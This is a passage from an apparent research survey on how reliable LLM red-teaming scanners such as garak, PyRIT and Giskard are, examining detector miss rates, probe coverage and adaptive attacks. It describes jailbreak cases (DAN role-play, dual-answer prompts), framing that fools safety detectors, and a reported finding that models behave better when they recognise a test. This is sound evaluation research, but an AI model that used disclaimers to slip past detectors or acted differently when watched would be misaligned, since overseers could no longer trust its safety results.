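A randomised trial could answer that question by offering scans to a random half of a group of shops and later comparing break-ins between the two halves. A cheaper but weaker test could use the change in version 4 of the card standard, which made scans compulsory for merchants with outside payment pages. Researchers could compare those merchants before and after the change, using merchants who already had to scan as a control group.

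## Labelled responses: how often LLM scanners miss a successful attack

Rahaman and colleagues built the flaws into the shop themselves, so they could count the ones each scanning service missed. Nobody can plant a known number of failures in a language model's replies, but people can read the replies after a scan and decide which ones are failures.

To measure how often a scanner misses a successful attack, researchers save every prompt and reply, label the replies independently of the scanner, and compare the labels with the detector's verdicts. They can then run a second detector on the same saved text, so any difference in the results comes from the detectors. Comparing labels with verdicts tests whether claim 2 (no reply was a failure) follows from claim 1 (the detector recorded no hit), but it can't reveal failures that the prompts never triggered.

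### Four scanners and 1,045 labelled replies

Brokman and colleagues ran the first study of this kind on LLM scanners. They sent about 5,000 prompts from garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval to four models (Llama 3 8B, Command-R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) and labelled 1,045 of the results by hand. For PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, they labelled 45 whole conversations.

Every scanner's detectors made errors. The highest margin of error was 37%, for garak's "context and continuation" attacks on Command-R. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied mostly on LLM detectors, were the most reliable overall, but PyRIT's margin of error on multi-turn attacks was 0.1% for one target and 22.7% for another.

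The 37% may include false alarms as well as misses. The paper calls it an "error rate in detecting successful attacks", which suggests a miss rate, but also describes it as misclassification, which could cover both. The recall of 0.63 in the earlier table of upper bounds treats the whole 37% as misses, so it is an illustration and not a firm measurement of garak's recall.

The figure also rests on few replies. Brokman and colleagues labelled 90 of garak's replies in this group, or about 22 per target if they divided them evenly. Eight errors in 22 replies would give an error rate of 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 57%.

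The labelled set excludes every reply whose outcome was ambiguous. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but detectors probably make more mistakes on ambiguous replies, so the error rates in a real scan may be higher. Each scanner also scored replies to its own prompts, so the replies PyRIT's detectors scored may have been easier to classify than those garak's scored.

### How a successful attack gets a pass

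In one of the paper's examples, a jailbreak prompt told the target to play DAN, a character without restrictions. The target agreed and offered to produce unethical content. Giskard's detector passed the reply because its rule treated the word "unethical", which often appears in refusals, as a sign of refusal.

A garak detector missed an attack because it searched the target's reply for "ANTI-DAN:", the name of a character described in the prompt, followed by a colon. The target wrote "ANTI-DAN here!" instead, so the detector passed the reply. This was a miss by the probe's own standard, since the target had taken on the role. But ANTI-DAN is so cautious that he won't explain how to bake a cake, and the target's reply was about safety. If the detector had caught this attack, the scan result would not have been clean, even though the reply revealed no harm.

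LLM detectors can also fail through faulty reasoning. One PyRIT attack prompted the target to give two answers to each question, one ordinary and one unrestricted. The target refused in the ordinary answer but gave advice on hiding one's tracks online in the unrestricted one. PyRIT's detector identified the advice but still marked the whole reply as a pass because it contained a refusal.

Four of the paper's five examples are misses. But Brokman and colleagues picked them to illustrate causes, so the examples don't show whether misses are more common than false alarms.

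### garak's detectors, category by category

In *When Scanners Lie*, Lidor Erez and colleagues tested a later version of garak, 0.13.2, in much more detail. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. They repeated each scan three times and collected about 23,000 replies. The repeats add little evidence because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply every time.

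Two detectors scored each reply. One was garak's default detector for the probe, usually a string matcher, and the other was the language model Grok-4.1 with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. They disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the continuation category to 97% in the misleading claims category.

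To find out which detector was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies without seeing the other verdicts. They call it the verifier. Judged against its labels, garak's default detectors were 72% accurate on average and Grok was 89% accurate. The averages conceal large differences:

| Category | Accuracy of garak's default detector | Accuracy of Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
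| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Grandmother prompts | 75.5% | 96.1% |
| Replay of training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Snowball | 99.0% | 99.3% |

(Snowball prompts are hard questions that tempt a model into a wrong answer.)

The default detectors beat Grok in four of the 22 categories in the full table. One of these categories tests whether a model will repeat passages from its training data. A simple comparison with the original text probably detects this better than a language model does.

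The 72% is an average over categories, not the accuracy of garak as a whole, so a category with 39 replies can count as much as one with 300. It also leaves out three categories, supposedly the ones where the two detectors mostly agreed, but the paper's figures conflict on this. Two detectors can't disagree more often than their combined error rates, which for snowball come to 1.7%. Snowball should have fallen below the 5% cut-off and been left out, but it appears in the table.

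Replacing the default detectors is cheap. Using Grok for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost just under $15. Replacing only the detectors where a switch would improve accuracy most raised average accuracy to 88.6% for $1.66. Erez and colleagues also tried a majority vote of Grok and two other language models, but its accuracy was 88.1%, slightly lower than Grok's alone.

### Which errors matter to a clean result

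Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, but only misses matter for a clean result, since a run that flags nothing has no false alarms.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies are failures. One detector finds all 300 but also flags 280 harmless replies. Another flags no harmless replies but misses 280 of the failures. Both are 72% accurate. A clean result from the first detector on similar replies would be good reason to think that none of them was a failure. A clean result from the second would be very little evidence of that, because its recall is only 7%.

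*When Scanners Lie* does not split the default detectors' errors into misses and false alarms. Its percentage for malware generation is consistent with 62 correct verdicts out of 300. The other 238 verdicts would hardly affect a clean result if they were refusals counted as malware, but would make one almost worthless if they were malware that the detector passed.

High accuracy is also compatible with low recall. If a target failed on 1% of the snowball questions, a detector that never recorded a hit would be 99% accurate but have a recall of zero.

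How a detector works gives some indication of the direction of its errors. MitigationBypass searches for refusal phrases, which makes it prone to false alarms. According to garak's reference pages, its phrases come from ChatGPT refusals in a dataset used to train Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and newer models may refuse in different words. The one detector error that Erez and colleagues illustrate is of this type, with a keyword detector counting a refusal as a successful attack.

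A clean result from MitigationBypass is therefore more informative than the detector's accuracy suggests. It shows that every reply contained a stock refusal phrase, which rules out plain compliance. A reply could still have refused and then helped, or used one of the phrases in another sense, as DAN did with "unethical".

Detectors that search for signs of failure, such as dan.DAN, tend to err by missing successful attacks. Erez and colleagues classify 82% of garak's detectors as rule-based, but that figure includes detectors that search for refusals as well as those that search for failures. The reference pages describe what a hit and a pass mean for many detectors, so users can often tell which kind of detector produced a clean row.

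### How good the verifier's labels are

The accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's labels being right. To check them, Erez labelled 200 replies by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed on 93%. Of the 14 disagreements, ten were replies that only GPT-5.2 labelled as successful attacks, and four were replies that only Erez did.

These counts and the paper's Cohen's kappa of 0.85, a measure of agreement beyond chance, imply that the verifier's recall was between 94% and 97%. This is good evidence that a strong language model with careful instructions can catch most failures. But three of the four misses were on controversial topics. The 200 replies were spread over 25 categories, or only about eight per category, so the verifier may have missed a large share of the failures on controversial topics.

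The verifier's errors also make the comparison less certain. If the verifier is wrong about 7% of replies, the true accuracy of garak's default detectors could be from 65% to 79%, and Grok's from 82% to 96%. These ranges don't overlap, so Grok is probably more accurate. But its lead may be smaller than it looks, because Grok and the verifier, both language models with similar instructions, can make the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a correct answer for Grok.

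One person's judgment is also a weak standard for ambiguous replies. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of prompts that solicit disinformation, had two people and an LLM detector score the same replies. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.962 on a US sample and 0.650 on an Indian one. The lower figure came from one strict reviewer; the other agreed with the detector every time. Moving the cut-off by one point on the scoring scale raised agreement to 0.985. If the strict reviewer had been the only one, the detector would have looked much less accurate.

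### What the ±33% range means

The ±33% range in *When Scanners Lie* is easy to mistake for a confidence interval.

For each category, the researchers calculated a range of Grok's ASR plus or minus the share of replies on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. If Grok's ASR is 30% and the two disagree on 10% of replies, the range is 20% to 40%. The verifier's ASR must lie within this range, because changing 10% of the verdicts can move the rate by at most ten percentage points. It would reach either end only if all the disagreements went the same way.

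The range accounts only for disagreement between two detectors. Unlike a confidence interval, it has no probability attached, and its width doesn't depend on the number of replies.

The range of ±33 percentage points describes Grok's scores, not those of garak's default detectors. For the defaults, the same formula would give ±79 points for malware generation and ±98 for misleading claims. Even for Grok, ±33 doesn't match the accuracy table, because 59.5% accuracy on controversial topics implies about ±40 points.

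If Grok recorded no hits on the DAN prompts, the formula would give a range from −7.7% to 7.7%, although negative values are impossible. The upper limit holds only if Grok's labels differ from the verifier's as often on the clean run as they did in the study. They might not, because the clean run could come from a model that fails in different ways.

Erez and colleagues found that each category's range had the same width for all three targets, and took this as a sign that detector uncertainty depends mainly on the type of attack. But they appear to have applied the same disagreement rate to all three targets within each category, which would make the widths equal regardless of how the targets behaved.

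### garak's own recall figures

garak comes with a file of measurements for the detectors that its developers have tested on labelled replies. garak's guide to the file lists two fields that bear directly on a clean result. One, hit_recall, is the detector's recall. The other, pass_precision, is the share of its passes that are correct, so subtracting it from one gives the false omission rate.

The false omission rate depends on the proportion of failures in the test set, so the published rate may not apply to the scan behind a clean report. In the hypothetical scan of 1,000 replies, 4% were failures and the false omission rate was 1.1%. The same detector would have a false omission rate of 20% on a test set where half the replies were failures. Recall doesn't change with the proportion of failures in this way, so it is the better figure to apply to a new scan.

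Even recall can mislead, because garak measures it against the failure that the detector was designed to find. The guide's example of a hit for dan.DAN is a reply that contains a DAN marker and goes on to comply. The guide also says that a string matcher with a poor score may not be faulty, since it does what its developers designed it to do, and that failures without the expected string show where the design could improve. That is a fair point about the software, but for a user with a clean report, the scan has still missed those failures.

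The file gives confidence intervals for F1 but not for recall, and only for detectors with at least 50 labelled replies. Recall can still be quite uncertain with 50 replies. If 25 of them were failures and the detector found 23, its recall would be 92%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 98%.

garak leaves detectors that it hasn't tested out of its rankings. The guide doesn't list them, so users have to search the file for each detector's name. If the name is missing, the detector's recall is unknown, even though garak's confidence intervals then treat the detector as perfect.

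### Outside tests of similar detectors

Both detailed studies of scanners' detectors come from Fujitsu Research, and Omer Hofman and Roman Vainshtein worked on both. Neither study seems to have been independently replicated. Brokman and colleagues published their labelled replies, so another group could at least check the labels. Other researchers have tested the kinds of classifiers and LLM detectors that scanners can use, and some of their results are more directly useful because they report recall.

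*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four detectors on 596 replies from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each reply, and a majority had judged about 270 to be failures. One detector was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for this purpose. The other three were small general-purpose language models given short instructions. The recall figures below are Gao's, and the other columns follow from the published rates.

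| Detector | Recall | Hits recorded | Failures missed | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 315 | 7 | 2.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 216 | 95 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 50 | 223 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 18 | 254 | 44% |

Attacks succeeded in nearly half the replies, but a scan that used Qwen2.5-3B as its detector would have reported an attack success rate of 3%. A user who had set the limit at 5% would have seen a clean result. The detector's precision was 89%, so someone who checked only the replies it flagged would have thought it was working well.

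These language models were small even by the standards of the time, and Gao did not tune their instructions. The HarmBench classifier had an advantage because the replies came from the set its developers used to validate it. The table is therefore a poor guide to the best current detectors, but it shows how badly a cheap detector can fail without any obvious sign.

Larger models have done much better. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts each labelled 700 replies to jailbreak prompts. Three language models agreed with them on 89% to 97% of replies, and the experts agreed with each other on 93%. By that measure, the best LLM detector was about as good as a second expert. But agreement, like accuracy, can be high even for a detector with poor recall if successful attacks are rare.

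### When the replies change

A detector with high recall on one set of replies may do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on replies from newer models under several kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the classifier was 45% accurate for one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate for another's. The other detectors in the study were also close to chance on average.

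At 50% accuracy on a balanced sample, a detector passes harmful and harmless replies equally often, so a pass is no evidence either way.

The test was harder than an ordinary scan, though. Another detector, StrongREJECT, had marked all 6,642 labelled replies as hits, so the test left out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical scan and are easy to score. Schwinn and colleagues also counted partial answers with warnings as harmful, and some detectors may apply a narrower definition.

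The study can't show how many failures StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it had passed. The clearest finding is that most of its hits were false alarms. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful according to the human labels. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) False alarms can make a safe model look unsafe, but they can't produce a clean result.

The study's comparison of detectors is more relevant to misses. The detectors were almost unanimous on some harmful requests and still wrong. When three detectors were all wrong in a set of harder cases, the fourth was right only 17% of the time. A reply that passes several LLM detectors may therefore have been checked less thoroughly than it seems, like a program that passes several scanners that share a database.

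LLM detectors can make some of the same mistakes and still disagree often. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared detectors on 563,216 question-and-answer pairs from 16 target models. Their agreement was 0.232, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement that low, changing the detector could easily turn a clean result into a failing one.

### Style and wording

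The instructions given to an LLM detector also affect its verdicts. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that an LLM judge's resistance to manipulation depended heavily on the model and the instruction template. "LLM detector" is therefore too vague a description for a scan report, since two tools can give the same model different instructions and get different results. garak's newer detector for attacks on AI agents, for example, gives its language model the attack prompt and details of the tool under attack, as well as the target's reply.

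The tone and style of a reply also affect how detectors judge it. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening shifted detectors' preferences by up to 98%. They also cite work by Francisco Eiras and colleagues, who found that small changes in style could greatly increase the number of misses.

Gao tested this on replies that each detector had correctly marked as hits, leaving the harmful text unchanged but surrounding it with harmless framing, such as an opening refusal or a statement that the material was educational. At least one kind of framing changed the verdict to a pass for 57% of Phi-3.5-mini's hits, 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's and all 16 of Qwen2.5-3B's. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4% of its hits. But when Gao used access to that classifier's internal workings to find text that would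 mislead it, the attack worked on 21 of 30 replies.

An ordinary target cannot see how its detector works, so the technical attack is weak evidence about routine scans. The framing result is more worrying, because models often apologise, add warnings or describe dangerous material as educational even when nobody is trying to fool a detector. A developer who trains a model to add more disclaimers could lower its ASR without making its answers less harmful.

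An opening refusal can mislead people too. Two annotators checked whether 80 of the replies whose verdicts had changed still contained the harmful content. They disagreed on five, all of which were still harmful. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one of the annotators.

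## Coverage: what a fixed set of probes leaves untested

Reading every reply in a scan can reveal failures that the detector missed, but not failures that the prompts never triggered. Finding those depends on coverage, the part of the possible failures, inputs and system components that the scan tests. People often describe coverage by naming a public list of risks, as in "covers the OWASP Top 10".

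### What an OWASP label means

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. garak labels its probes with the risks they relate to, and users can run all the probes for one risk or group the results by risk. A label means only that the probe tests some instance of the risk. The grandmother probe for Windows 10 keys has the label llm06, for leaks of sensitive information, so its six passes count as coverage of that risk, but they are no evidence about whether a bank's chatbot reveals account details.

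NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, the manual for a service that runs garak, lists the probes assigned to each label. The risk names below come from OWASP's 2023–24 list.

| Label | Risk | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| llm01 | Prompt injection | 80 |
| llm02 | Insecure output handling | 24 |
| llm03 | Training data poisoning | 0 |
| llm04 | Model denial of service | 1 |
| llm05 | Supply chain | 8 |
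| llm06 | Sensitive information disclosure | 32 |
| llm07 | Insecure plugin design | 0 |
| llm08 | Excessive agency | 0 |
| llm09 | Overreliance | 16 |
| llm10 | Model theft | 21 |

Three of the ten risks have no probes, so a report that groups results by risk can't show a failure for any of those three. Leaving out training data poisoning is reasonable because it happens before anyone can send the model a prompt.

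A large number of probes can also give a misleading impression of coverage. OWASP's *LLM10* describes model theft as the unauthorised copying of a company's model. Of the 21 probes labelled *LLM10*, 18 test whether the model repeats text from its training data, and the other three test whether it will discuss certain topics. A model could pass all 21 even if its weights were stored on an unprotected server.

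The numbering also depends on the edition of OWASP's list. In the 2025 edition, number six is excessive agency, meaning that an AI system can do more than it should. garak's newer probe for AI agents links to that 2025 entry but is labeled llm08, the risk's number in the older list. Someone using the 2025 list would take a clean llm06 row as evidence about excessive agency, when the probes in that row mostly test for leaks.

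Results can differ widely even among probes with the same label. Three llm01 probes test whether a model obeys instructions planted in a text it is supposed to process. For LFM2-24B-A2B, a model from Liquid AI, AVID (2026) lists 253 passes out of 256 with facts about the Eiffel Tower, 167 out of 168 with internet registration records, but only 130 out of 256 with a translation task between English and Chinese. All three probes use the same detector, which searches for set phrases, so some of the 126 failures on the translation task may be false alarms. Still, a user who ran only the first two probes and allowed a failure rate of up to 5% would have seen a clean result for this kind of attack.

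### What a default run includes

Most users probably run the default set, which in garak 0.18.0 means the probes marked as active. The service described in NVIDIA's manual has its own default set, which includes 86 of the 178 probes the manual lists. A default run sends about 79,000 requests and collects three replies per prompt, so it uses roughly 26,000 prompts.

| Kind of coverage | In the service's default run | In garak, but not in that run |
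|---|---|---|
| Types of failure | Slurs, malware, false claims, repeated training text, invented software packages and others | Profanity, threats, five sets of risky questions and others |
| Inputs | Text, nearly all of it English | Images and audio |
| System parts | Instructions planted in documents, links that could leak data | An agent's tools |
| Repeated attempts | Three replies per prompt, one attacker model that adapts | Attacker models that refine a jailbreak over many tries |

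The default run also leaves out a few probes in garak's top tier of importance, including both versions of a jailbreak called DRA.

In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues stated that all of garak's probes were in English. garak's *Translation Support* now explains how to set another target language, and garak's *langservice* describes the translation component that probes and detectors share. The user has to set this up, and the attacks are still translations of English ones. A trick that depends on a pun or local slang may not survive translation, and tricks that only work in Japanese would not be in the set. If the detector reads a machine translation of the reply, a translation error could also cause it to miss a failure.

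Derczynski and colleagues also excluded problems in the wider system, such as code execution and weak access controls. garak can now scan a complete application, but it doesn't necessarily test each part separately. Its probes for planted instructions paste a hostile document straight into the prompt, so they test how the model responds to the document, not how the application's search function selects documents or who is allowed to upload them.

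The agent probe uses an attacker model that studies each of the agent's tools and tries up to five times to misuse it, learning from the replies. The probe is off by default. The user can list the tools in a file, and otherwise the probe asks the agent which tools it has. If the agent omits its email tool, it could get a clean result even though that tool was never tested.

Permissions are even harder for a scanner to cover. Whether a chatbot may read a customer's file depends on which customer is logged in, and a scanner with only one test account has no other customer's file to try to open.

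### Why there is no coverage percentage

Developers of ordinary software can measure what share of a program's lines their tests run. The OpenMRS tests ran about 20%, which was low enough to be a warning. This measure is useless for a language model, because a harmless question and a successful attack run almost exactly the same code and differ in the numbers that the code multiplies.

Counting inputs doesn't work either. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10^500 possible 100-token prompts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and nobody knows how many of the rest matter, so dividing 26,000 by 10^500 doesn't give a useful measure of coverage.

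A scan's coverage of failure types cannot be expressed as a percentage, because there is no total to divide by. Derczynski and colleagues call these types an "open class", meaning that nobody can know the full set, even for a single model.

Coverage can be pictured as a grid, with attack techniques along one side and the failures they aim to cause along the other. garak's newer "intent" probes come close to building one. The original grandmother probe uses one technique for one aim, getting product keys. garak's *Writing a Probe* describes a newer version that combines the same plea with many aims from a catalogue. With 10 techniques and 50 aims, the grid would have 500 cells, and a scan that tried 400 of them could report 80% coverage. If somebody published an eleventh technique the next day, the same scan would cover 400 of 550 cells, or 73%. The percentage describes how much of the current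 catalogue the scan used. A cell counts as covered whether the scan tried one prompt there or a thousand.

(An intent probe can also run without testing anything. If the user's filters leave no aims, it sends no prompts and the scan carries on, much like the garak line that reads 0 out of 0.)

The catalogue isn't a random sample of possible attacks. According to the same guide, garak's developers accept a probe only if it adds something new and if research or experiments show that it has worked somewhere. They also want each probe to have at least about 30 prompts. These rules are sensible for a free tool, since each probe takes time to maintain and costs every user money to run. But they mean that the set follows published attacks and can't include one that someone is keeping secret.

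Even with a complete list, a percentage would need weights, because some failures matter more than others. garak sorts its probes into tiers, but a probe's importance depends on the system, according to garak's explanation of the tiers. That explanation includes a rough alternative ranking centred on deployed systems, which would generally put probes that hide a request in an unusual encoding in the third tier, whereas NVIDIA's table puts them all in the first or second.

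Brokman and colleagues compared the coverage of four scanners by the number of attack types, the number of prompts and the share of prompts that succeeded, and garak came out ahead. Such a comparison can show that one scanner covers more than another, but not how much both leave out. The share of prompts that succeed also falls as the target models improve. A prompt that fails against every current model adds to the number of tests but makes a clean result little more informative.

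### How probes go stale

A developer can make a model pass a public probe by training it on the probe's prompts. This can also happen by accident, because the prompts are on the web and can end up in the training data.

Suppose 30 of a probe's 100 prompts work on a model. After the model is trained on the probe's prompt file, none work as written, but 25 would still work if an attacker reworded them. The success rate in the scan falls from 30% to zero, while the attacker's falls only from 30% to 25%.

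Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot". Scores rise over time, while the share of prompts that still represent real attacks shrinks. They ran into this with garak's first attacker model, which they had trained on a public collection of conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. They noted that model developers had used the same conversations as examples of what not to say.

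That attacker, a small model based on GPT-2, still got toxic replies from all seven target models, at rates from 1% for GPT-3.5 to 27% for OPT 6.7B. Stale material can therefore still find failures, but a pass no longer shows whether a model resists the technique or has only learned the examples.

The default settings narrow coverage further. garak has components called buffs that paraphrase, translate or encode a prompt before sending it, but the default configuration of NVIDIA's service uses none, so most targets get the published wording. Three of the service's default probes, which have "Cached" in their names, send jailbreaks that an algorithm generated in advance. According to garak's reference page, one of these methods, TAP, is cached because running it live takes two more language models, one to write attacks and one to rate them. Caching avoids running those models, but the cached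 prompts were not made for the model under test. Even the live version tries only one harmful request by default.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can also pass a scan by recognising that it is being tested, which is different from recognising an attack. A model that refuses a DAN prompt because it recognises the jailbreak will also refuse a real attacker who pastes in the same text, but one that refuses because the conversation looks like an evaluation may not refuse when the conversation looks real.

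Models can often tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested whether models could identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline.

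The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether recognising one changes their behaviour. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report Anthropic published with the model in 2025, has some evidence on behaviour. In about 13% of transcripts from automated audits, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

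Those audits used long, staged scenarios about the model's own conduct, while a typical scanner sends short requests for harmful text. The effect on a garak run could be smaller, since a model trained to refuse malware requests has little reason to treat a test differently. It could also be larger, because few real users send 26,000 hostile prompts in a row, many of them well known. Given the Sonnet 4.5 result, test recognition could plausibly make a clean scan too optimistic, but the result doesn't show by how much.

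### Fixed probes and adaptive attackers

The most direct way to test claim 4, that a system withstands people who adapt, is to let people or programs adapt their attacks to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions this way. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adjusted their methods to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

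This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of fixed and adaptive testing, because the defences stayed the same and only the attackers changed. The adaptive attackers had a lot of computing power, so the result shows what a determined opponent can do rather than what an average user will do. Still, a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks was almost no evidence that the defences would resist adaptive ones.

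Whether a scan finds a failure depends partly on how many attempts it makes. For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou and colleagues invited the public to attack 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, made an agent break a policy. For most of the policies, nearly all the agents committed a violation within 10 to 100 attempts, although a 3% rate could count as nearly clean in a scan report. The agent probe in garak stops after five attempts per tool by default, so even an adaptive probe can return a clean result only because it stopped early.

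Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that attacks in a benchmark of planted instructions from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. The rates rise more slowly than they would if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, because attacks succeed far more often in some scenarios than in others. Even so, a scan that tried each scenario once would have missed most of the scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 100 attempts.

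Adaptive testing can also measure improvement that fixed probes miss. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to find them rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both models might pass the same set of old prompts, in which case a scan would show no difference between them.

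Scanner makers have been moving in this direction. *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* (Rivera Campos, 2025) describes Giskard's older open-source scanner as basic and presents a commercial successor that has more than 40 probes and adapts its attacks during a conversation. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't compare the scanner's attacks with those of skilled people.

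Fixed probes are still better for comparing versions of a model. If a probe was clean last month and has 20 hits today, the developer knows that something other than the probe changed. With an adaptive attacker, the extra hits may come from a change in the attacks. Fixed probes are also a fair test of how a model handles people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, and there are probably far more of them than experts who would spend seven hours on an attack.

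### How far the software record carries over

LLM scanners share several limits with software scanners. Static analyzers for software and string-matching detectors in LLM scanners both search for patterns written in advance, so both miss flaws that take an unfamiliar form. Both kinds of scanner also face flaws that nobody has discovered yet. And just as a web scanner can't find flaws on a page it never reaches, an LLM scanner can't find flaws involving a tool it never tries. These similarities are good reasons to expect LLM scanners to miss a lot, and to miss some types of failure more than others.

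Lipp and colleagues measured a miss rate of 47% to 80% for a commercial analyzer, but that range can't be quoted as the miss rate of an LLM scanner because the two cases differ in three ways.

A static analyzer normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same code. A language model's replies to the same probe vary, so the chance of finding a weakness depends on how many replies the scan collects. If a weakness causes a failure in 1% of replies to a probe, a scan that collects five replies will miss it 95% of the time, even with a perfect detector, while one that collects 1,280 will almost certainly find it.

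Conventional software and language models also differ in what counts as a flaw. Reading past the end of a list in memory is a mistake in almost any C program, whatever its purpose. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a language model fails only relative to a policy. Two operators with different policies could run the same scan on the same model, get the same replies and correctly calculate different miss rates.

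The third difference is that there is no agreed list of all the weaknesses in any LLM in use. Lipp and colleagues could count misses because they started from 192 known vulnerabilities. A comparable figure for an LLM scanner would combine the share of a model's weaknesses that the prompts trigger with the share of those that the detector then catches. Hand-labelled replies can supply the second share, but calculating the first would require a full list of the model's weaknesses.

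## Documents and surveys: how scan results enter deployment decisions

Companies have to decide whether to release a system even though nobody can tell them what share of its weaknesses a scan missed. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer the question "Do these results have scientific validity?" with "No". They claim only that a higher pass rate on a probe is better than a lower one, and the scores have no common scale.

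In August 2025, Leon Derczynski, the lead author of the garak paper, proposed summarising a whole scan in one score. Derczynski explained in a design note for garak that results were spread over so many probes that only an expert could judge them, and that a team that had fine-tuned a model had no easy way to compare it with another. But Derczynski ruled out a percentage, because 100% "sounds like a target is fully secure, but garak can never show this". The developers adopted the proposal in January 2026, with a scale from 1 to 5.

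### How garak turns a scan into one number

The score combines pass rates with Z-scores, which compare the target with other models. To calculate Z-scores, garak's developers run the probes on a reference group of recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from any provider. According to garak's *Calibration*, a target's Z-score is how many standard deviations its pass rate is above or below the group's average.

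Suppose the reference models pass 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A target that passes 55% of the time has a Z-score of +1, which is about where garak's "much better than average" label begins, even though the detector marked 45% of the target's replies as hits. On an easier probe, where the reference models average 99% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a target that passes 95% of the time has a Z-score of −2, which garak labels "much worse than average".

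garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how the single score is calculated:

1. For each pair of probe and detector, garak grades the pass rate and the Z-score from 1 (awful) to 5 (great) and keeps the lower grade.
2. It takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the top two tiers of importance, and ignores the lower tiers.
3. It averages the two results, counting the top tier double, and rounds to one decimal place.

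The harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a low grade pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. If a scan has 20 top-tier grades, nineteen 5s and one 1, the ordinary average is 4.8 and the harmonic mean is 4.2. If all the second-tier grades are 5, the final score is 4.4. Few readers would guess from a 4.4 that the target got the worst possible grade on one of the most important tests. With 100 top-tier grades instead of 20, the same failure would give a final score of 4.9.

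A target with no hits can still score well below 5, because the score also depends on how other models perform. If every reference model passes a probe every time, a target that does the same has a Z-score of 0, which is average. That presumably earns a 3, and garak keeps the lower grade, so the target would score 3 despite its perfect pass rate.

The developers call relying on this score instead of the full report "a security risk" and make no exceptions. They also warn that the same target will probably score worse on later versions of garak. They don't explain why, but new probes may find more failures, and better reference models raise the average. Two scores are comparable only if the version and settings match. Garak prints a checksum with each score, and scores with different checksums can't be compared.

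MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives a similar warning about AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good result "does not mean that your model is safe", only that the test did not identify critical weaknesses. MLCommons describes the benchmark as having only "negative predictive power", meaning that only a bad result is informative. Taken literally, this understates the value of a good result, because a large number of clean replies puts an upper bound on the failure rate for similar prompts, provided the detector's recall is known.

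### Scans in model cards, tutorials and approvals

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and risks. The safety page of the card for one NVIDIA model, intended for customer service and for reading healthcare and financial documents, lists garak among the safety evaluations but gives no garak result, version or list of probes. For another test, AEGIS 1.0, the page gives a pass mark of at least 95% overall and no failures in the category for sexual content about minors. NVIDIA also had every reply about suicide and self-harm reviewed individually. A buyer can judge whether those requirements are strict enough, but can conclude almost nothing from the mention of garak.

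Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined documentation in 7,902 projects on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Projects that documented evaluations were much more likely to also document risks. But 789 high performers from the site's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable, so a model's popularity or benchmark score does not reliably show that its developers have described its weaknesses.

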